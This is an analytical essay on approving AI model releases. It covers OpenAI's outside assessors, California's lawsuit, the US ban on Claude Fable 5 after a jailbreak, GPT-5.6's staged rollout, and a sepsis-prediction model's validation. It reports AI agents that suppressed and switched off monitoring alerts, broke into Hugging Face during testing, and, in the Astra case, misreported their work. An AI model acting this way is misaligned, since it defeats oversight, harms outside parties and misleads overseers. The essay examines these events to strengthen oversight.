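OpenAI has used outside testers for years. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains that their results help inform the company's deployment decisions and guard it against confirming its own beliefs. In September 2026, Altman promised to go further by giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would get access to its internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the programme also helps meet a commitment OpenAI made in the White House Accord.

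Apollo Research and Transluce, two of the four outside assessors, have described their own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by thezvi, presents OpenAI's terms for all four at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
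| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, after OpenAI has asked for any redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction of confidential information |
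| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests and safety case documents | A report under its own editorial control, after redactions, with nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons from the work, which is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

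None of the four has an announced power to stop a release. They can test and advise. Transluce comes closest to having that power, because it will give its full, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee and can raise concerns there directly. The committee is the one body that can delay a launch, but it would still have to choose to act on an alarming report.

The assessors' other source of influence is the right to publish, but Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce had been on site in September under these terms and had caught Astra misreporting its work, it could have told OpenAI and the committee but not the public, because Astra was never released. After a release it could have published, but customers would already have been using the model. The rule keeps the public uninformed before release, when an outside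 warning would be most useful.

Apollo Research has a broader right to explain the limits on its work. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so. Transluce will likewise report which requests for access OpenAI granted and which it declined, so readers will know what access was withheld.

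Conversations with staff are harder to replace. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), employees outside an approved list may approach Apollo's assessors, but the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee who thinks a manager has hidden a test result is unlikely to come forward on those terms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat either. Before the GPT-4o launch, an assessor with that access could have read the staff's worries about sycophancy.

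Limited time also restricts what outsiders can learn. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, had a total of six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face breach. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts this in a wider attack on the new programme, in which OpenAI often approves the assessors' staff and decides whom they may talk to. The magazine is not a neutral critic, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Transluce itself writes that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee.

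OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also says that assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the list. A company that lets outsiders see unreleased models and source code has good grounds to screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, which removes a common reason to please a client. Goodfire's findings, by contrast, go first to the researchers whose models it is helping to improve, and Thezvi thinks this arrangement looks like contract work.

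The more basic gap is that nobody in the first phase is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The assessors examine models, training and tests. To learn why Astra failed and another model passed, they would also need to see how OpenAI makes decisions from test results. OpenAI and Transluce intend to include this in a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

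### The case for the developer and the case against

Astra looks like a good argument for leaving approval with the developer. The model failed in ways that a customer would struggle to detect, and OpenAI found the failures before any customer had access to the model. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that most safety testing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still takes place inside the companies. In-house testers can catch a weakness during training, when engineers can still change the model.

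But the developer knows more about the model partly because it decides what outsiders can see. Transluce will read raw chains of thought, and METR will sample checkpoints from a training run. Once outsiders have that access, the developer's knowledge is no longer a reason for it alone to approve the model. Whoever approves a model needs the developer's evidence and enough skilled people to interpret it. For now only the developer has both. Six assessors on a four-month visit can't match staff who have worked on the model from the start, though a public authority with a permanent team on site might.

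The argument from interest is that a company that earns money from releases will judge its own models too kindly. In a simple model of this, let $G$ be what the developer earns from a release, $D$ the damage to the developer if the model fails badly, $E$ the damage to everyone else, and $p$ the probability of such a failure. Leaving aside the benefits to customers, a developer that counts only its own money releases the model when $p < G/D$. A developer that counts everyone's losses releases it only when $p < G/(D+E)$. With $G=1$, $D=4$ and $E=6$, in billions of dollars, the first limit is 25% and the second is 10%. Both developers would release a model with a 5% risk and hold back one with a 40% risk, but only the first would release a model with a risk between 10% and 25%.

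This is why shelving one model is weak evidence of OpenAI's restraint. If Astra was plainly bad, a purely selfish company would have shelved it too. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny in September 2026, which raised $D$ because another public failure would have done it far more harm than in a quiet year. Holding back a borderline model while rivals were shipping and scrutiny was low would be better evidence of restraint.

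OpenAI was under considerable pressure to release Astra. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. People familiar with the matter put its annual revenue at about $40 billion in August, up from $24 billion at the end of 2025, while Anthropic's had gone from $9 billion to $47 billion by May. OpenAI says that its new requirements slow its releases, and they did slow Astra's, but the company still decides how much delay to accept.

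OpenAI also chooses how to organise the people who test its models. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed models for severe and catastrophic risks, and moved senior members into other teams. An OpenAI spokesperson told ETV Bharat, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The disagreement may partly be about whether specialists with a common boss still make up a team. This matters for approval because, under the original framework, the Preparedness team evaluated the models and the Safety Advisory Group reviewed its work. Neither account establishes that the evaluators now answer to managers with launch dates to meet, but if they did, the Safety Advisory Group would be getting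 its evidence from people with a stake in the result.

Three former employees see the terms for the new assessors as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI fired them, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face breach. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make remaining staff more careful about what they tell an assessor.

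### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on the same day that the company announced its assessors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he blames the Hugging Face breach on a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, which is the argument from interest made as a legal accusation. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its safeguards.

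The suit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices. The second is that the company's testing is a public nuisance, an activity that harms a community or a considerable number of people. No court has ruled on either claim.

OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that since the breach the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

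According to the complaint, OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That number comes from cases OpenAI reported itself, and they are not 80 confirmed attacks. Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents in internal use had suppressed monitoring alerts and switched monitoring off. Even a plaintiff with subpoena powers therefore depends heavily on what the developer noticed and chose to record, and Bonta says the true extent of the problem remains unknown.

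The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is very little for a company with $40 billion in revenue, though a court might count violations differently. The other requests matter more. Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which would reduce the reward for taking risks, and he wants a judge to order the company to change how it works. Such an order could give an outsider the power to forbid a test, which none of the four assessors has. But a court can issue one only after somebody sues, and the state filed this case four months after the breach.

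## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026: the US government decides

In June 2026 the federal government moved much faster than California, forcing a model out of use three days after its release. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either version without a licence. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality on the spot, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

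### A voluntary review and a compulsory licence

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, uses classified tests to decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A leaked draft had proposed 90 days, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* links the cut to objections from industry. The order also states that its section on new models does not authorise mandatory licensing of their release.

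The licence requirement of 12 June came from export law instead. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. He relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a section of the export regulations, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. These rules cover civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

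The government did not publish the letter, so outside lawyers at first had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* named the right statute but pointed to the department's powers over weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had regularly used such letters to restrict chip exports to particular buyers in China, but had never used one to keep a product from every foreigner in the world. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that it is also unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question and a model replies. The user receives text, while the model stays on the company's servers.

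Export law also made the ban depend on nationality, although an American criminal could have misused Fable 5 as easily as a foreign one. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including any who worked on the safeguards. It became a full recall only because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned its clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products faced an interruption even if all their staff were American.

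### What officials had seen

The government acted after learning of a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. According to Hellard, in *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is said to have discussed the matter with US officials. A House committee later asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, about a Wall Street Journal report on Jassy, and he declined to confirm or deny it, according to S&P Global.

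Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also write the same demonstration of an attack. If that is right, a foreign spy could have got everything in Amazon's report from other models despite the ban.

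But this account comes from a company with a commercial interest in the decision, since its best product was offline. Someone had found a gap in the safeguards within three days, so officials may have cared less about these particular vulnerabilities than about what else the safeguards would let through. The department gave no public explanation, so outsiders could not weigh the two views against each other.

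The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* relays a report that Anthropic had worked with the government to look for flaws in Fable 5, and that officials raised no objection when the company announced the release. The officials who tested the model and those who later banned it may not have shared information.

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. This makes sense if the danger depends mainly on who uses a model, because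 the government knew who these users were.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to the older model Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

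The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If they meant the old ones too, CAISI's tests do not explain why the model had to go offline.

Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on procedures for these and later models, and to report malicious activity, according to DW. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The department therefore had approval over continued use as well as release.

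### Why users do not report misuse

When the GPT-4o update and GPT-6.1 Astra malfunctioned, they did things that their users had not asked for or would not have wanted if they had understood them. Misuse is different because the model does what its user wants. If a criminal gets a model to write code for a cyberattack, the safeguard has failed, but the only person who sees the failure benefits from it. The victim, such as a hospital whose records the attacker has locked, will seldom learn which model wrote the code, or whether a model wrote it at all.

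The user notices such a failure at once but has good reason to keep quiet. The deployer has little reason to report it either. Suppose a software company offers its customers an assistant built on Fable 5, and one customer uses it to attack a stranger. The company still has a paying customer and has received no complaint. It may not know about the attack, and if it does and reports it, it could lose business and face questions about its own controls.

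Safeguards that are too strict produce complaints, because a programmer whose harmless request the system refuses will notice straight away. Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin of safety. Many users complained that the safeguards were too broad, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

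These complaints can be misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose users make a million requests a day that touch on computer security, and 100 of them are malicious. A loose filter stops 90 of the malicious requests and 1% of the harmless ones. A strict filter stops 99 of the malicious requests and 5% of the harmless ones.

The loose filter lets ten malicious requests through and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones. The strict filter lets one through and blocks about 50,000. If one in 50 people with a blocked harmless request complains, switching to the strict filter raises complaints from about 200 a day to about 1,000. Users send no praise for the nine extra malicious requests it stops, so a company that relied on user feedback would choose the loose filter.

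Somebody therefore has to actively look for misuse. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes how the company reviews an account's activity across several conversations. A single request to find a weakness in code may come from an attacker or from the code's maintainer, and a longer record can help tell them apart. Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly so that it could investigate jailbreaks.

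Outsiders can also search for gaps, as Amazon did. Amazon is a partial exception to the rule that deployers keep quiet, because its cloud business offers Claude models to customers. But its own researchers found the gap, and most deployers don't have its large security staff. An intelligence agency may have seen attacks that no company knows about, which is one reason to give a public authority a role in the decision.

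### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

On 25 June, news broke that the government had asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6, from general release. The request came from two White House offices, those responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began a preview with about 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company had been briefing officials on the model for a month.

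Accounts differ on whether the government approved anything. The Information reports that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. In its public announcement, OpenAI said only that it had shared the participants' names with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) explain in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that, in practice, OpenAI supplied names and officials gave feedback.

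When the restrictions ended in July, a White House official denied that the administration had cleared the model. The official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when and how widely to release their models (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026).

As the official said, the executive order makes the review voluntary, but few companies in OpenAI's position would refuse it. OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department take a rival's model off the market. The Information also reported that Lutnick phoned Altman after OpenAI had shared its plan with senior officials, and warned him not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies.

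It is hard to hold anyone accountable for an approval that the approver denies giving. If someone had used GPT-5.6 in a serious attack soon after its release, the White House could have said that OpenAI chose to release it, and OpenAI could have said that officials had tested the model and raised no objection. A recorded sign-off would have settled in advance who had to answer for the decision.

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found flaws in the code behind two major web browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" level for cyber risk. The company also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request.

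CAISI then ran further tests, while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). His comments are weak evidence that the review improved the model or its safeguards, because he had good reason to be polite to people who could delay his next release.

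### Should the government have a veto?

The risk of misuse is a strong reason to give a public authority a veto. Most of the harm from misuse falls on strangers, whom neither the developer nor its customers have enough reason to protect. A public authority can act for them and hold every developer to the same standard.

Even Anthropic objects mainly to the procedure, not to the government's power to block a model. In its statement on the day of the ban, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety rules, likewise told CNN that the government may properly recall a dangerous model, but he described the approach at the time as "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless" (Gold, in *White House asks OpenAI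 to limit its next model release*).

A fair procedure needs a published standard, but in June 2026 the government had not said how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. Anthropic believes that no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks. If that is correct, a rule against any jailbreak would stop every new model.

Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that scores a jailbreak on four points:

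- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone can find or obtain the technique

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first point and probably low on the second. A scale like this would give officials and companies something specific to argue about. But the companies drafting it would also be subject to it, so somebody else should set the score that triggers a recall.

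It was also unclear whose approval a developer needed. Commerce banned Fable 5, two White House offices asked for the limits on GPT-5.6, and CAISI tested both models. Under the executive order, the NSA's director decides which models the review covers. A developer can satisfy one agency and still face objections from another, as both companies did.

Vague powers also leave room for favouritism. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and some observers saw the ban as further punishment. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the ban was a legal attack on Anthropic specifically or extreme caution about national security (Kahn, 2026, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus was less sympathetic to Anthropic and argued that a company that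 keeps calling its product dangerous should expect a government to believe it.

The later limits on GPT-5.6 make it less likely that the ban was only about Anthropic. Still, OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order with penalties, although Bove cites a Politico report that officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Both companies were also preparing to go public, a time when a government that can shut off a company's main product has considerable leverage over it. Without published criteria or a right of appeal, a company has no good way to show that officials treated it unfairly.

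The last objection is that government approval causes delay. OpenAI argued that restricted access keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems, and Altman told staff that it was "not our preferred long term model". The commentator thezvi, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, dislikes opaque case-by-case decisions but thinks the first few weeks of delay do little harm, because developers need some of that time for other preparations. He expects delays of several months to erode the American lead over China. By that measure, the 13 days between GPT-5.6's preview and its public release did little harm. The 18 days of controls on Fable 5 did more, because customers were already relying on the model when they lost access to it.

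Thezvi also notes that such a veto slows release but not development. The developer can keep training the model and testing it internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Alternatives to case-by-case approval

The review in the June executive order was meant to replace these improvised decisions, and the agencies had until 1 August to design it. It would let officials test a model early and help choose its first users, but not block a release, because the order rules out mandatory approval.

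The White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies, also relies on outside scrutiny. OpenAI's programme of outside assessors helps it meet a commitment under the accord, but the company has not announced that any assessor can stop a release.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, puts some of this scrutiny into law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own published rules, but the law gives it no power to approve or block a model before release. The report supports this design as a way to gather evidence while the risks are still uncertain, but recommends that California strengthen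 independent evaluation and incident reporting. Developers and governments are drawing on the same small pool of experts. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on it, has moved to OpenAI.

Two other California proposals, both introduced in 2025, concern outside reviewers of AI. SB 813, as introduced, would have let state-designated private bodies certify AI developers, giving those developers a stronger defence if they were later sued for harm. A developer refused certification could still have released its model, but with more legal risk. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules on their independence. This would have made their reports more trustworthy but would not have given them a veto.

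SB 53 has also inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Carnegie's report. To the extent that Illinois's SB 315 follows California's model, outsiders can examine and report on a developer's claims, but the developer still decides whether to release the system.

Reports and audits suit problems that build up slowly, such as a company cutting back its safety testing year after year. They are less useful against a new jailbreak, which attackers can exploit within hours. Somebody needs the power to stop a model quickly in such cases. A law could limit that power to a few weeks and require officials to publish their reasons and hear an appeal. Lutnick's letter of 30 June instead leaves the Commerce Department free to impose the licence requirement on Anthropic again.

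## A sepsis warning model in US hospitals: what local testing found

The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff which patients may be developing sepsis. No single decision governed its use in every hospital, whereas the Commerce Department took Fable 5 away from every user with one letter. Hundreds of American hospitals switched the sepsis model on, many before any large independent test had appeared.

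Sepsis is an extreme response to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in hospital have it. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but doctors often can't tell whether a patient has sepsis until it is well advanced, so even a few hours' warning would be valuable.

### How the model reached the wards

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021. It released its sepsis model as part of that software in 2018. Epic built the model using data from 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organisations. The model is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that combines weighted risk factors. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets.

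Epic approved the release, and each health system then decided whether to use the model and when it should raise an alarm. At Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical center, the hospital operations committee chose a threshold of six, within Epic's suggested range of five to eight. Choosing a threshold determines how easily the alarm goes off but doesn't establish that the model works. Hospitals that didn't test the model themselves had to rely largely on Epic's figures to judge whether it worked.

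Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. To understand this measure, pick at random one patient who develops sepsis and one who does not. The AUC is the probability that the model gave the first patient the higher score, with ties counting as half:

$\text{AUC} = P(S_{\text{sepsis}} > S_{\text{no sepsis}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_{\text{sepsis}} = S_{\text{no sepsis}})$

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a perfect model scores 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the alert threshold, so a hospital can't raise it by changing the threshold.

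### The test at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against the records of 27,697 adults across 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of six, it raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases.

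For 1,000 admissions, these results work out roughly as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The model catches 22 of the 66 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of one third. Only 22 of its 181 alerts, or 12%, are correct. The absence of an alert offers little reassurance, because 5.4% of patients without one have sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients.

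Clinicians had also treated most of the 22 patients in time without needing the model. Only about five had not received timely antibiotics. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* explains that "timely" means before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Staff would have to check 181 patients to find those five.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's to how Epic defined sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, Epic had built a model to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise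 and when. Singh thought this definition was not the one that mattered to patients, though he did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis.

### What a nurse would notice

A nurse who responds to an alert and finds the patient recovering normally has seen a false alarm. In the example above, she would see about seven false alarms for every correct alert. But when the model misses a case, her screen shows no alert, just as it shows none for the 775 patients the model correctly does not flag. If one of the 44 missed patients gets worse, the staff treat him and have little reason to check his score from that morning. An alert that arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics may even make the model look good, because it matches her judgment.

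If the nurse cares for 50 such patients in a month, she would get about nine alerts, one of them correct, and the model would miss about two cases. Even if she noticed both, she could not tell from so few patients whether the model misses a third of all cases or two thirds. To find out, somebody has to collect records from thousands of hospital stays, work out without relying on the model which patients had sepsis, and count how many of those cases it missed.

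Feedback from staff can also make the problem worse, as user complaints could with Fable 5's filters. People who are tired of false alarms will ask for a higher threshold, which leads to more missed cases that they can't see.

### Warnings that came after the doctor had acted

The Michigan test still counted some predictions made after doctors had started to act. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital and scored the model in three ways.

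| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's decision to treat could raise the score. When Kamran and colleagues removed the predictions made after such orders, the model did no better than chance.

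The strictest test may be a little harsh, because a doctor can order a blood test without suspecting sepsis, and any model has less information early in a stay. The AUC of a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but the original model's fell further. The same software in the same hospital scored 0.87 or 0.47 depending on which predictions were counted, so an AUC is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know which predictions it includes.

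Some evidence favours the model. A before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after an alert based on the model was introduced. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) warn that the study identified cases through billing codes. Greater attention to sepsis may also have led staff to record milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alert saved nobody.

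### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic rejected the 2021 findings. In a statement reported in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold. It said this would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag more possible cases, but doctors and nurses on the wards would want a higher threshold. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, and that customers had "complete transparency" into it.

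The point about thresholds is only partly right, because a higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms but more missed cases, and the AUC would still have been 0.63. The 183 patients are the "about five per 1,000" in the example, and finding each one took 38 alerts. Epic may have told its customers a great deal, but outsiders cannot check documents that only customers can read. McKnight's Senior Living quotes the researchers' complaint about "confidential, non-peer-reviewed model performance documents" for proprietary models in general.

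Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different method, combining many small decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had adapted it to their own data. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the second version performed better than the first at every site. Unlike with the first version, the results broadly supported Epic's own figures, which were 0.83 to 0.86.

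The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases differed among the four sites. Michigan needed 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. At these thresholds, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The difference matters for approval because if Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, and ward staff would not have been able to tell.

Mass General Brigham, a large health system in New England, tested its own retrained copy of the model before deciding whether to use it. For more than five months, the model scored patients and stored its predictions without showing them to clinicians. Across 198,494 encounters, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89, which did not drop when they excluded predictions made after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. The AUC fell to 0.75 when they excluded predictions made after the first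 order for lactate, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. At a balanced threshold, staff would have had to assess about nine patients to find one with sepsis.

A silent test protects patients while the hospital gathers evidence, but someone still has to decide how to count the results. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version at Tufts Medicine near Boston without retraining it. Judged by each patient's highest score, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and raised six false alerts for every true one. When the researchers instead checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The second result is closer to what nurses experience, because they have to respond to alerts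 as they come.

The sepsis totals for the second version also leave out patients whose sepsis nobody treated. Under the definition that Wong and colleagues used in 2026, a patient counts as having sepsis only if a clinician ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. None of these three tests measured whether the second version saves lives.

The old version stayed in use after the bad result was published. Michigan itself kept using it for live alerts until it switched to the second version in late 2024, more than three years after the first study. The researchers who tested the model apparently could not veto its use, although the hospital may have reasoned that a weak alarm was better than none. In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

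### Can hospitals do this work?

Academic medical centres ran most of these tests, and they had research staff who could question Epic's definitions. Many hospitals have no such staff. *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. In the survey, 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those users got models from the company that supplied their health record software. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% for bias. Hospitals that built their own models, belonged to a larger health system or had high operating margins were more likely to test.

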